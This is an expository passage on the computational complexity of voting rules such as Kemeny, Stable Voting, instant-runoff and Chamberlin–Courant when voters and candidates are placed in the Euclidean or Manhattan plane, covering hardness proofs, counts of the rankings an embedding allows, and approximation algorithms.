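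Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou proved in *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) that finding the winner is PSPACE-complete for both versions. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. It contains both NP and Θ₂ᵖ. The reduction starts from logical statements of the form "there is an x such that for every y …". Each variable has two candidates, one for "true" and one for "false", and dropping one fixes the variable's value.

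Two more candidates, C and D, compete to win. Their margins over the variables' candidates are the largest in the election, so these pairs come first in the list. For a "there is" variable, C's pairs come before D's, so C wins if at least one value leads to a win for C. For a "for every" variable, D's pairs come before C's, so C wins only if both values lead to a win for C. C therefore wins the election exactly when the statement is true.

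This result also holds in the Euclidean plane, although Dickey and colleagues do not say so. In their elections, every contest has a winner and all the margins are different. They double the margins to make them even, then use McGarvey's method to build a profile. Replacing each of McGarvey's pairs of voters with two voters on the circle gives the same margins. The number of voters grows as the fourth power of the number of candidates, so the reduction still takes polynomial time. Both versions of Stable Voting are therefore PSPACE-complete for two-dimensional Euclidean profiles.

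The Manhattan square cannot produce these elections, because candidates on the same side tie. In the following table, "derived" marks results that follow from published theorems but that no paper seems to state.

| Problem | Unrestricted preferences | Euclidean plane | Manhattan plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a Kemeny or Slater ranking | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Recognising a Kemeny winner | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-complete (derived) | Θ₂ᵖ-complete (derived) |
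| Recognising a member of the Banks set | NP-complete | NP-complete (derived) | Not settled |
| Recognising a member of the tournament equilibrium set | NP-hard | NP-hard (derived) | Not settled |
| Recognising a ranked-pairs winner for some order of ties | NP-complete | NP-complete (derived) | Not settled |
| Recognising a Stable Voting winner | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete (derived) | Not settled |

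The Kemeny winner result for the Manhattan plane relies on Peters's observation that the problem stays Θ₂ᵖ-complete after one divides every arrow in two.

Dickey and colleagues' program can still find Stable Voting winners in small elections, with up to about 30 candidates, and each additional candidate roughly doubles the time and memory required.

### Other p-norms

Escoffier and colleagues conjectured that Kemeny rankings are also NP-hard to compute for the remaining p-norms, those with 1 < p < ∞ and p ≠ 2. No proof seems to have been published. But when the input consists only of rankings, one can derive the result by moving the voters far from the candidates.

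A very distant voter ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of their coordinates. With p = 4, for example, a voter far away in the direction (2, 1) ranks them by 8x + y, highest first. The weights are the cubes of 2 and 1, because the exponent is p − 1. A voter in the opposite direction has the reverse ranking. For any p strictly between 1 and ∞, any weights can be obtained by choosing the direction.

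If candidate i is at (2^i, 4^i), then a, b and c are at (2, 4), (4, 16) and (8, 64). A voter who scores candidates by 11x − y gives these three 18, 28 and 24, and so ranks them bca. A voter who scores them by y − 9x gives them −14, −20 and −8, and so ranks them cab. These are the same two rankings that made c beat a on the circle.

This works for every voter in the circle construction. For a candidate at (2^i, 4^i), the score y − sx equals (2^i − s/2)² minus a constant, so it orders the candidates by how far 2^i is from s/2. The voters on the circle order them in the same way, some from nearest to furthest and some from furthest to nearest. Every profile from the circle construction therefore has an embedding in the plane for every p strictly between 1 and ∞, and the hardness results that rely on the circle also hold for these values of p. Extending them to inputs that include the embedding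 would also require showing that the coordinates are short enough to write down in polynomial time.

The method fails for Manhattan distance because the exponent p − 1 is then 0, so both weights are equal in size. For instance, all distant voters to the north-east rank the candidates by x + y, unless they are almost directly north or east.

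## Hardness carried over from elections with few voters or few candidates

The circle construction replaces an election with a new one that has the same majority margins, so it works only for rules that depend on nothing but margins. A simpler argument leaves the voters' rankings alone:

1. With either distance, as noted earlier, every profile with n voters has an embedding in n dimensions, and every profile with m candidates has one in m − 1 dimensions.
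2. An embedding in d dimensions also works in any larger number of dimensions, with every extra coordinate set to 0.
3. Suppose a problem is NP-hard for profiles with three voters. All of these profiles are 3-Euclidean and 3-Manhattan, so an algorithm for either domain would have to solve them too. The problem is therefore NP-hard in three or more dimensions with either distance.

The problems remain hard even when the input includes the embedding, because a computer can calculate the coordinates in polynomial time. With Manhattan distance, n voters and m candidates, the coordinates are whole numbers no larger than nm + 2m. With straight-line distance and three voters, it is enough to place each voter m² units from the origin.

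### Kemeny rankings with four voters

A service that combines the results of several search engines has few voters (the engines) and a huge number of candidates (the web pages). Dwork and co-authors studied this situation in 2001 and proved that Kemeny rankings are NP-hard to compute with four voters. Peters reports that Biedl and co-authors corrected a minor error in the proof in 2009.

Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, give a short version of the proof. As in the proof for the Manhattan square, they split every arrow in two by adding a new point. For example, if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the new points x, y and z turn this into a cycle of six candidates, a, x, b, y, c, z. Four voters can produce it:

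| Voters | Rankings | Pairs on which the two voters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | axbycz, czbyax | a over x, b over y, c over z |
| 3 and 4 | xbycza, zaycxb | x over b, y over c, z over a |

Each pair of voters disagrees on everything else, so the six arrows have a margin of 2 and all other contests are ties. The same method works for any network because every new point has one arrow coming in and one going out. Voters 1 and 2 can both rank the new point just below the point the incoming arrow comes from, and voters 3 and 4 can both rank it just above the point the outgoing arrow leads to. Four voters are therefore enough for a network of any size, and Kemeny rankings are NP-hard to compute in four dimensions with either distance.

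Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy with two voters, because each voter's own ranking is one. The three-voter case stayed open for 25 years.

### Kemeny rankings with three voters

In July 2026, Peters and Madarasi independently proved that three voters are enough for NP-hardness. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found Peters's reduction. Peters then simplified it with further help from AI models and verified it in the proof checker Lean.

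Peters's reduction starts from maximum cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides. The reduction's main component is a group of six candidates whom the three voters rank AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF. Every head-to-head contest in this group is two to one. The group has exactly two Kemeny rankings, ABCDEF and DAEBFC, with 18 disagreements each.

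Each point of the network gets its own copy of the group, and the copy's order in the Kemeny ranking determines the point's side. Each link gets two extra candidates. One causes fewer disagreements if at least one end of the link has the order ABCDEF, and the other causes fewer if at least one end has the order DAEBFC. Both reductions are possible only if the ends are on different sides, so a Kemeny ranking cuts as many links as possible. In the full construction, each letter stands for a block of candidates, large enough that the extra candidates cannot make a group's best order anything other than these two.

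Kemeny rankings are therefore NP-hard to compute in three dimensions with only three voters. They were already known to be hard to compute in the plane, but the planar constructions need two voters for every arrow. It seems to be unknown whether three voters, or any other fixed number, are enough for hardness in the plane. Every profile with three voters and up to seven candidates fits the Euclidean plane, so a single group of six candidates does too, but the full elections are far larger.

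The gap between the best and worst rankings is also wider in the three-voter elections than in the 20-candidate election on the circle, where the worst ranking had only about 1.1% more disagreements than the best. In the group of six, the worst rankings, such as FEDCBA, have 27 disagreements, 50% more than the best.

Madarasi also proved that, with three voters, recognising a Kemeny winner is Θ₂ᵖ-complete and checking a proposed Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short proofs. All margins in these elections are 1, so the Kemeny rankings are also the Slater rankings and the same results hold for Slater's rule. The results for Slater's rule fill a gap for Manhattan distance, because the proof using the Manhattan square relies on ties. In three or more dimensions, Slater rankings are NP-hard to compute even without ties.

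The argument also works for rules that use more than the margins. The egalitarian Kemeny rule selects a ranking that minimizes the largest number of disagreements with any single voter. Adding two voters with opposite rankings leaves every margin the same but can change the rule's result. Madarasi proved that finding such a ranking is NP-hard with three voters, so it is also NP-hard in three dimensions with either distance.

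### Rules that need more voters

Bachmeier and colleagues looked for small electorates that produce the majority patterns in existing hardness proofs. They start with one voter, whose ranking decides every contest between two candidates by one vote. They add pairs of voters who agree on some contests and disagree on the rest. Each pair shifts the margin by two votes in the contests where its voters agree, which is enough to reverse the first voter's preference. The elections in the hardness proof for the Banks set need two such pairs, so five voters are enough. Those for the tournament equilibrium set need three pairs, or seven voters.

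Ranked pairs allows ties and depends on the order of the margins. Four pairs of voters, with no extra starting voter, produce the required margins of 2 and 4, so eight voters are enough.

| Problem | Number of voters known to be enough for hardness | Hard with Manhattan distance in |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a Kemeny or Slater ranking | 3 | 2 or more dimensions |
| Finding an egalitarian Kemeny ranking | 3 | 3 or more dimensions |
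| Recognising a member of the Banks set | 5 | 5 or more dimensions |
| Recognising a member of the tournament equilibrium set | 7 | 7 or more dimensions |
| Recognising a ranked-pairs winner for some order of ties | 8 | 8 or more dimensions |

The first row relies on the Manhattan square for two dimensions. For the last three problems, the complexity with Manhattan distance seems to be unknown between two dimensions and the number in the table. The proof for ranked pairs covers elections with eight voters and with ten or more, but not with nine. It still covers nine dimensions, because the eight-voter profiles fit there too.

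This method does not work for Stable Voting, because the margins in the elections that Dickey and colleagues use are all different, and a fixed number of voters can produce only a fixed number of different margins.

Elections with randomly placed voters often have simpler majority patterns than those in these proofs. Bachmeier and colleagues placed 51 voters and up to 21 candidates at random in the plane and computed the fewest voters that could produce the same majority victories. This number is always odd when there are no ties, and it is 1 only if there is no cycle. With nine candidates, the average over 30 elections was 1.6, so at least 21 of them had no cycle, and sorting the candidates by their pairwise wins would have given the Kemeny ranking. With 21 candidates, the average was 2.87, and at least 14 of the 30 elections had a cycle.

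### Three candidates in the plane

Chen and colleagues embed all six rankings of three candidates in the Manhattan plane, with candidates a, b and c at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0).

| Voter at | Distance to a | to b | to c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 3 | 5 | 7 | abc |
| (4, 0) | 0 | 8 | 4 | acb |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 7 | bac |
| (0, 4) | 8 | 0 | 4 | bca |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 5 | 1 | cab |
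| (0, 1) | 5 | 3 | 1 | cba |

Straight-line distance gives the same rankings from the same positions. Any number of voters can be placed this way, because voters with the same ranking can share a point. Any problem that is hard with three candidates is therefore hard in the plane with either distance, even if the input includes the coordinates.

The embedding matters for problems that can be NP-hard with only three candidates, such as manipulation by voters with different weights. It does not help with the winner problems discussed so far. With three candidates, for instance, finding a Kemeny ranking only requires scoring six rankings.

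### Dodgson and Young winners

The argument fails for Dodgson's rule, Young's rule and the Chamberlin–Courant rule because all three are easy to compute when either the number of voters or the number of candidates is fixed.

| Rule | Fixed number of voters n | Fixed number of candidates m |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Try all 2ⁿ sets of voters to remove | Try how many voters to remove for each of the m! rankings |
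| Dodgson | Try how many places to raise the candidate in each ranking, at most mⁿ combinations | Try how many voters with each ranking should raise the candidate by each number of places |
| Chamberlin–Courant | If there are at least n seats, elect every voter's favourite; otherwise try all committees, fewer than mⁿ | Try all committees, at most 2ᵐ |

For example, computing a Dodgson score this way with three voters and 100 candidates requires checking at most a million combinations. These problems can be hard only when the numbers of voters and candidates both grow, and then the number of dimensions that guarantees an embedding, min(n, m − 1), grows too.

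The circle construction does not help either, because these rules use more than the margins. Suppose three voters have the rankings bcpd, cdpb and dbpc. Candidates b, c and d form a cycle, and each of them beats p by 2 to 1. The Young scores of b, c and d are 1, but p's is 3, because some rival still beats p whichever one or two voters remain. Adding two voters whose rankings are opposite to each other, bcdp and pdcb, leaves every margin the same, but removing the bcdp voter then ties p with all three rivals. This lowers p's score to 1, so all four candidates are Young winners.

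Dodgson scores can also change while the margins stay the same. In the earlier example with two abpc voters and two acpb voters, p's score was 6, because p could pass a only after passing b or c. If two voters with the rankings pabc and cbap join, p can pass a in cbap with a single swap, and the score falls to 5.

In 2022, Elkind and colleagues listed the complexity of finding Dodgson and Young winners for d-Euclidean preferences as an open problem, and it seems to remain open for two or more dimensions. In *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2026), Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues write that they know of no direct algorithmic advantage from preferences in more than one dimension, despite considerable effort by researchers.

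### Instant-runoff winners

Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places among those remaining. Ties for last place can affect the result, as in the seven-voter example (three abc, two bca, two cab), where b and c have two first places each. Eliminating b gives its two votes to c, who then beats a by 4 to 3. Eliminating c gives its two votes to a, who then beats b by 5 to 2. So a and c each win under some way of breaking the tie.

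The winner is easy to compute if the order for breaking ties is fixed in advance. Without a fixed order, it is NP-hard to determine whether a given candidate can win, as *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) notes, crediting Conitzer and co-authors. Ties that leave more than one possible winner are fairly common. *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2019) reports them in 9.2% of the profiles in PrefLib, a public library of preference data.

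Neither hardness argument applies to this problem. The rule depends on first places, which the margins do not determine. With a fixed number of candidates, a computer can try every order of elimination. With n voters, at most n candidates have any first places. The rule eliminates the others first, and their order does not matter because removing them changes nobody's first choice. That leaves at most n candidates and at most n! orders to try.

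Elkind and colleagues also listed this problem as open for structured preferences, including single-peaked ones, and it seems to remain so. It appears to be unsettled even when voters and candidates are on a line. A hardness proof for the line would apply in every higher dimension, but a fast algorithm for the line would not settle whether the problem is hard in the plane. In experiments by Jiang and co-authors on random single-peaked profiles, the Condorcet winner was usually the only possible winner.

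## Searching the rankings that an embedding allows

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in the plane even when the input includes everyone's coordinates, but the coordinates still rule out most rankings. A ranking fits an embedding if some point in the space has that ranking, whether or not a voter is there. When the space has few dimensions, a computer can list every ranking that fits and choose the one with the fewest disagreements with the voters.

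### How many rankings fit

With straight-line distance, each region between the bisectors has its own ranking, so the number of rankings equals the number of regions. Three candidates a, b and c at the corners of a triangle give six regions. A fourth candidate, d, adds three bisectors, one with each of the others. The three old bisectors cut each new one into four pieces. The new bisectors cross each other only on old ones. For example, the bisector of a and d meets the bisector of b and d at a point equally far from a, b and d, which is also on the bisector of a and b. Each piece therefore splits one old region in two, which gives 6 + 3 × 4 = 18 rankings.

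In the same way, the m-th candidate adds m − 1 bisectors, and the old ones cut each of these into (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 + 1 pieces. Smith (2014), in *D-dimensional orderings and Stirling numbers*, gives the resulting formula for the plane:

number of rankings = (3m⁴ − 10m³ + 21m² − 14m + 24)/24.

*Counting Distance Permutations* (Skala, 2008) proves the corresponding rule for any number of dimensions in order to calculate how much storage a type of database index needs.

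| Candidates | All rankings | Most that fit a line | Most that fit the plane | Most that fit three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 29 | 351 | 2,311 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 46 | 916 | 10,366 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 191 | 17,006 | 937,556 |

I. J. Good and Nicolaus Tideman published a general formula for the number of rankings in 1977. For m candidates in d dimensions, the number is |s(m, m)| + |s(m, m − 1)| + … + |s(m, m − d)|, where the Stirling number |s(m, k)| counts the permutations of m objects that have k cycles. For ten candidates in the plane, this gives 1 + 45 + 870 = 916. In *Perpendicular Dissections of Space*, Zaslavsky found an oversight in their proof and gave a new proof of the formula.

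For fixed d, the number of rankings an embedding allows grows like m^(2d)/(2^d d!), because there are about m²/2 bisectors, and h hyperplanes can cut d-dimensional space into about h^d/d! regions.

Which rankings are missing depends on where the candidates are. If one of four candidates, x, is inside the triangle formed by the others, the six missing rankings are those with x last. No voter can rank x last because at least one corner of the triangle is always further from the voter than x is. That corner lies beyond the line through x at right angles to the direction from the voter to x.

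With Manhattan distance, Skala's informal experiments produced at most 18 rankings of four candidates in the plane. The true maximum is 19, which Escoffier and colleagues reached with candidates at (0, 8), (10, 10), (4, 1) and (8, 3). The extra ranking is possible because one pair of bisectors can cross twice. For larger m, they showed the maximum in the plane grows like m⁴, as it does with straight-line distance, but left the exact formula open. In any fixed number of dimensions d, the maximum grows no faster than m^(2d), because each bisector is made of a limited number of flat pieces. Manhattan distance can still allow more rankings than straight-line distance. Skala found five candidates in three dimensions with at least 108 rankings, while the straight-line maximum is 96.

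In *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026) placed candidates at random and listed the rankings that fit their positions, to measure how well these cover the set of all rankings. They computed the average number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn a ranking into the nearest one that fits. For eight candidates, where two rankings can be up to 28 swaps apart, the average was about 8.7 swaps with candidates on a line, 6.1 in a square and 3.9 in a cube. A smaller set of rankings can have a lower average distance. A caterpillar group-separable domain has only 128 rankings of eight candidates, compared with 351 for the square, but the average distance to it is 5.4 swaps.

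### Finding the best ranking that fits

The algorithm that Hamm, Lackner and Rapberger present in *Computing Kemeny Rankings From d-Euclidean Preferences* (2021) takes an embedding with straight-line distance and finds the ranking with the fewest disagreements among those that fit. This is the restricted Kemeny ranking. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the bisectors of all pairs of candidates and the regions between them.
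2. Build a network with one point for each region, and link the regions that share a wall. The length of a link is the number of candidate pairs whose bisector contains that wall, which is usually 1.
3. Compute the shortest route between every two regions.
4. For each region, add up the lengths of the routes to all the voters, and return the ranking with the lowest total.

The length of the shortest route between two regions equals the number of candidate pairs that their rankings order differently. Every route must cross the bisector of each such pair, and a straight line between the regions crosses each of these bisectors once and no others.

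The running time is proportional to m^(4d), because the algorithm compares every pair of regions, and there are roughly m^(2d) regions. With 20 candidates in the plane, there are up to 145 million such pairs. If voters may be indifferent between candidates, the time grows roughly as m^(4.746d + 2). Hamm and colleagues ask whether the exponent has to depend on the number of dimensions.

A computer can find the lowest total without computing each region's total separately. Crossing the bisector of a and b reverses only that pair in the ranking, so the total changes by the majority margin between a and b. The computer can therefore calculate all the margins once, find the total for one region, and then move through neighboring regions, adding or subtracting a margin at each bisector it crosses. Once the margins are known, this takes time proportional to m^(2d). Faliszewski and colleagues use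 the same shortcut to find the nearest ranking that fits.

Hamm and colleagues' algorithm also works for the egalitarian Kemeny rule if it minimizes the maximum distance to a voter instead of the sum of distances. Without the restriction to rankings that the embedding allows, Madarasi's proof for three voters implies that the rule is NP-hard in three dimensions.

For Manhattan distance, one can divide the space into cells by extending the flat pieces of every bisector across it, then take one point from each cell and use the margins to compute the total for that point's ranking. This also takes polynomial time for fixed d.

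### When the Kemeny ranking does not fit

On a line with an odd number of voters, the Kemeny ranking is the median voter's ranking, so it is always one of the rankings the embedding allows. In the plane it may not be. For example, suppose candidates a, b, c and x are at (0, 5), (−4, −3), (4, −3) and (0, 0), so that x is inside the triangle formed by the other three.

| Voter at | Distance to a | to b | to c | to x | Ranking |
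|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−7, 4) | 7.1 | 7.6 | 13.0 | 8.1 | abxc |
| (−1, −6) | 11.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.1 | bcxa |
| (7, 3) | 7.3 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 7.6 | caxb |

Candidate a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. All three also beat x by 2 to 1. The Kemeny rankings are abcx, bcax and cabx, with 7 disagreements each. None of them fits the embedding, because all three put x last and no point in the plane is further from x than from all three corners. The restricted Kemeny rankings are the three voters' own rankings, with 8 disagreements each.

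A different embedding of the same three rankings avoids this difficulty. In it, a is at (0, 40), b at (−4, 1), c at (4, 1) and x at (0, 0), and the voters are at (−10, 25), (−1, 15) and (10, 21). Their rankings are still abxc, bcxa and caxb, but the point (−1, 25) now has the ranking abcx. The restricted Kemeny ranking therefore depends on the embedding as well as on the votes. Hamm and colleagues ask how hard the problem would be if the algorithm could choose a new embedding that fits both the voters' rankings and the resulting ranking.

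### How many extra disagreements the restriction can cause

Hamm and colleagues state that a restricted Kemeny ranking has at most twice as many disagreements with the voters as a Kemeny ranking. To see why, let T be the Kemeny ranking's total number of disagreements with all n voters, and take the voter whose ranking is closest to it. Her ranking has at most T/n disagreements with the Kemeny ranking, the average per voter. Another voter can disagree with her about a pair only if one of the two disagrees with the Kemeny ranking about it. Over all n voters, her ranking therefore has at most T + n × T/n = 2T disagreements. Her ranking fits the embedding, so the restricted Kemeny ranking, which is the best one that fits, has at most 2T as well.

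For any profile, the best of the voters' own rankings is within a factor of 2 of the optimum, so this argument barely uses the embedding.

Since the chosen voter does not disagree with herself, the bound falls to (2 − 2/n)T, or 4T/3 for three voters. The largest ratio in the poster by Hamm and colleagues is 8/7, the same as in the example above. But the ratio can reach 4/3 in a profile without a majority cycle. In one example, a and b are at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), c and d are at (0, 15) and (0, −15), and e and f are at (−20, −20) and (20, 20).

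| Voter at | Ranking |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | abcdfe |
| (1, −2) | abdcef |
| (−2, 1) | bacdef |

Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer c to d, and two prefer e to f. They agree on every other pair, so the Kemeny ranking is abcdef, with 3 disagreements. A point with this ranking would need a positive x (to be closer to a than to b), a positive y (to be closer to c than to d) and a negative x + y (to be closer to e than to f), which is impossible. The best rankings that a point can have are those with 4 disagreements.

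Each additional dimension allows one more pair of candidates and one more voter in this design, which gives a ratio of 2d/(d + 1) in d dimensions. The ratio is 1.5 in three dimensions and approaches 2 as d grows, so no guarantee better than 2 holds in every dimension. In the plane, the worst possible ratio is somewhere between 4/3 and 2.

The restricted Kemeny ranking rarely does this badly when voters and candidates are placed at random. Hamm and colleagues generated 7,800 elections in the plane, with 3 to 15 voters and 4 to 7 candidates. The restricted ranking was optimal in 98.9% of them, and in the other 84 it had between 0.8% and 11% more disagreements than the optimal ranking. Failures rose from 1 of the 1,950 elections with four candidates to 52 of the 1,950 with seven. Even seven candidates have only 5,040 possible rankings, which a computer can check one by one, so the experiments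 do not cover elections large enough to need the faster algorithm.

### A substitute or a different rule

Hamm and colleagues argue that if points in a space explain the voters' preferences, a point in the same space should also explain the result. Their argument is reasonable if the result must correspond to a position, such as a party's platform, and the coordinates come from a trusted source.

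The restricted version may not put a Condorcet winner first, even when there are no majority cycles, whereas the Kemeny rule always does. For a replacement for the Kemeny rule, this is a more serious defect than a few extra disagreements. In the last example, suppose there are two voters at (1, 1), two at (1, −2) and three at (−2, 1). Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, beating b by 4 to 3 and every other candidate unanimously. The Kemeny ranking is again abcdef, now with 7 disagreements, and the embedding still does not allow it. The only restricted Kemeny ranking is bacdef, with 8 disagreements, which puts b ahead of a. The restricted version is therefore better regarded as a different voting rule that often gives the same result.

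If the coordinates are known, one could also ignore the rankings and choose the point with the smallest total distance to the voters. Hamm and colleagues show that this, too, can go against the majority. Suppose two candidates are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and three voters are at (3, 6), (3, −6) and (−10, 0). Two voters prefer the candidate at (1, 0), but the point with the smallest total distance is about (−0.46, 0), closer to the other candidate. Moving the first two voters one unit to the right changes nobody's ranking but shifts this point to about (0.54, 0). The restricted Kemeny ranking depends only on which region each voter is in, not on how far away the voters are.

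### Approximation without an embedding

Finding a ranking with close to the fewest disagreements doesn't require an embedding. *How to Rank with Few Errors* (2007), by Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy, gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme for the Kemeny rule. For every profile and any fixed ε > 0, the scheme finds a ranking with at most 1 + ε times the minimum number of disagreements. With ε = 0.01, that ranking has at most 1% more disagreements than the minimum, while the restricted Kemeny ranking can have a third more, even in the plane.

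The scheme does not contradict the NP-hardness of finding a Kemeny ranking, because its running time does not stay polynomial if the answer must be exact. The number of disagreements is a whole number, so an exact answer is guaranteed if the error is less than one disagreement. If the minimum is a million disagreements, this requires ε to be below one in a million. As elections grow, ε has to shrink, and the running time rises steeply as it does.

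## Electing committees in two dimensions

When voters and candidates lie on a line, the Chamberlin–Courant rule is easy to compute because each voter's favourite candidates are next to each other, so dynamic programming can fill the seats from left to right. In the plane, a voter's favourites are the candidates inside a disc around her, and discs have no such order. Finding the best committee there is NP-hard, even when the input includes everyone's coordinates.

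### From intervals to discs

Suppose every voter must have a committee member among her top r candidates. On a line, each voter accepts an interval of candidates, and the method described earlier fills the seats from left to right. In the plane, each voter accepts the candidates in a disc, and the task is to choose k candidates so that every disc contains at least one of them. This is a hitting set problem.

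Discs can form loops, unlike intervals on a line. If three candidates are at the corners of an equilateral triangle and a voter is at the midpoint of each side, each voter's top two candidates are those at the ends of her side. This gives the earlier example in which a linear programme elects half of each candidate. The method that removes such fractions on a circle does not work in the plane, where many loops can interlock.

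The egalitarian Chamberlin–Courant rule chooses a committee to minimise the worst rank that any voter gives to her favourite member, where a first choice has rank 1. Mustafa and Ray (2010) note in *Improved Results on Geometric Hitting Set Problems* that choosing the fewest points that hit every disc in a set is NP-hard, even when all the discs have the same size. This did not settle the voting problem, in which the discs must contain the same number of candidates rather than have the same size. Sonar, Suri and Xue (2022) proved in *Multiwinner Elections under Minimax Chamberlin-Courant Rule in Euclidean Space* that the voting rule is also NP-hard in two or more dimensions.

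### Chains that carry a signal

The proof starts from planar monotone 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas made up of clauses with three variables each. A positive clause is true if at least one of its variables is true, and a negative clause is true if at least one is false. One can draw the variables along a horizontal line, with the positive clauses above it and the negative clauses below, and connect each clause to its variables by paths that don't cross.

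Sonar and colleagues build these paths from steps of length 1. Each step has four candidates, at distances 0.49, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 from its start, and a voter at each candidate's position. The number of seats equals the number of steps plus the number of variables, and every voter must have a committee member among her top four candidates. The top four candidates of the voter at 0.8 all belong to her own step, so each step needs at least one seat. Each variable has its own group of four candidates, which also needs a seat, so no seats are left over.

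The voter at 0.49 links each step to the one before it:

| Candidate | Distance from the voter at 0.49 |
|---|---|
| Her own point | 0 |
| 0.8 on the same step | 0.31 |
| 0.9 on the same step | 0.41 |
| End of the previous step | 0.49 |
| End of the same step | 0.51 |

The candidate at a step's end is only this voter's fifth choice, so if that candidate wins the step's seat, the previous step must elect its end candidate too, and so must every earlier step back to the variable. Electing the candidate at 0.9 instead satisfies all the voters on the step, whichever candidate the previous step elects. A chain can thus carry an "on" signal, if its end candidates win, or an "off" signal, if the candidates at 0.9 win.

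A variable's four candidates are very close together, two above the horizontal line and two below. A chain going up can be "on" only if the top candidate has the variable's seat, and a chain going down only if the bottom one has it. So the variable can support either its positive clauses or its negative clauses, but not both.

Each clause has one voter and one candidate at the same point. The voter's other three top candidates are the ends of the three chains that lead to the clause, each at distance 1 from the voter. The committee has no seat left for the clause's own candidate, so at least one chain must be "on". A suitable committee therefore exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The construction also works in more dimensions, with every extra coordinate set to 0.

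Approximating the best worst rank is hard too. Sonar and colleagues add large crowds of candidates, but no new voters. These crowds come directly after the few acceptable choices in the important voters' rankings. If the formula can be satisfied, the best worst rank is still at most 4. Otherwise, every committee leaves some voter with a representative ranked behind a whole crowd. Electing someone from a crowd does not help, because each step has two crowds beside it, and for each crowd, some voter ranks all of the other crowd ahead of it. For any fixed ε > 0, it is therefore NP-hard to guarantee a worst rank within a factor of m^(1 − ε) of the optimum. Even a factor of √m, which is 100 when there are 10,000 candidates, is NP-hard to guarantee in general.

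### A good worst rank without the best one

An algorithm can still guarantee a reasonable worst rank in absolute terms. Suppose there are 100 candidates and 10 seats. With arbitrary rankings, each of the 1.7 × 10¹³ possible committees could have a voter who ranks its ten members last. Whichever committee wins, some voter then ranks even their favourite of its members 91st.

Once 100 candidates have fixed positions in the plane, voters can rank them in at most 12,092,026 different ways, by the formula given earlier. A random committee of ten includes none of a particular voter's top 77 candidates with probability about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸. Across all the possible rankings, this happens for at most about 0.8 rankings on average. Because that average is below one, at least one committee gives every voter a member in her top 77, however many voters there are.

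Sonar and colleagues use ε-nets to get a bound that improves much faster as the number of seats, k, grows. An ε-net is a subset of the m candidates that includes at least one from every disc containing at least a fraction ε of them. In the plane, there is always an ε-net with at most C/ε members, where C is a constant, and a computer can find one in polynomial time. The algorithm sets ε to C/k, so the net fits into k seats. Every disc with at least Cm/k candidates then contains a committee member, and the worst rank is O(m/k), meaning at most a constant times m/k. In three or more dimensions, the known nets are larger by a factor of log(1/ε), which gives a bound of O((m/k) log k).

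With 100 candidates and 10 seats, the planar bound is of order 10, compared with 91 for arbitrary rankings. Sonar and colleagues do not give the constant, so this does not guarantee rank 10. If the constant were 10 or more, the bound would be at least 100, which any committee would meet. The difference is clearer with a million candidates and 1,000 seats, where m/k is 1,000, while some voter's favourite member could be in place 999,001 with arbitrary rankings.

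No algorithm can improve the planar bound by more than a constant factor. In one example, 100 candidates are evenly spaced on a line, with a voter beside each one. A committee of ten leaves the other 90 candidates in at most 11 gaps, so some gap contains at least nine. A voter in the middle of that gap, or at its outer end if the gap is at the edge of the line, has at least nine non-members closer to her than any member, so she ranks her favorite member tenth or lower.

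If every candidate is also a voter, the same algorithm finds a worst rank within a constant factor of the optimum in the plane. The plane around any candidate c can be divided into six 60-degree sectors. If two other candidates are in the same sector, the one farther from c is closer to the other candidate than to c, so as a voter she ranks that candidate above c. This means c can be among the top s choices of at most 6(s − 1) + 1 candidates, counting c. With 100 candidates and 10 seats, some member must represent at least ten candidates. A worst rank of 2 would allow at most seven, so every committee has a worst rank of at least 3. This limit doesn't apply to the crowds in the inapproximability proof because they contain no voters.

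### Extra seats or slightly larger distances

A committee with slightly more than k members can match the best k-member committee on worst rank, the lowest rank any voter gives her favorite member, and is easier to find. For each r from 1 to m, draw a disc around each voter that contains her top r candidates, then look for a small set of candidates that hits every disc. Mustafa and Ray found an approximation scheme for this problem. *Improved Local Search for Geometric Hitting Set* (2015) describes their method, which starts with any set that hits every disc and repeatedly replaces a fixed number of its points with one fewer, as long as the set still hits every disc. In the plane, the smallest r for which this produces a set of at most (1 + ε)k candidates gives a committee whose worst rank is at least as good as that of the best k-member committee.

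The running time is polynomial in the input size, with an exponent of order 1/ε². Allowing one extra seat in ten makes this exponent about 100 times some constant, so the algorithm finds a good solution in polynomial time but is not practical. In three or more dimensions, Sonar and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly elects the candidate who hits the most remaining balls. This method needs O(k log m) seats.

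Allowing a fixed number of extra seats does not make the problem easy. If an algorithm could solve it with, say, two extra seats, one could give the algorithm three copies of a hard election, placed far apart. At least one copy would get no extra seat, so the algorithm would have to solve that copy with the original number of seats.

Another approach keeps the committee at k members but allows voters' representatives to be somewhat further away. Let r be the best possible worst rank, and let d(v) be voter v's distance to her r-th choice. Sonar and colleagues find a committee with a member within 3d(v) of every voter v:

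1. Among the voters without a member within three times their distance d, choose the voter v with the smallest d(v).
2. Elect any candidate within d(v) of her.
3. Repeat until every voter has a member within three times her distance d.

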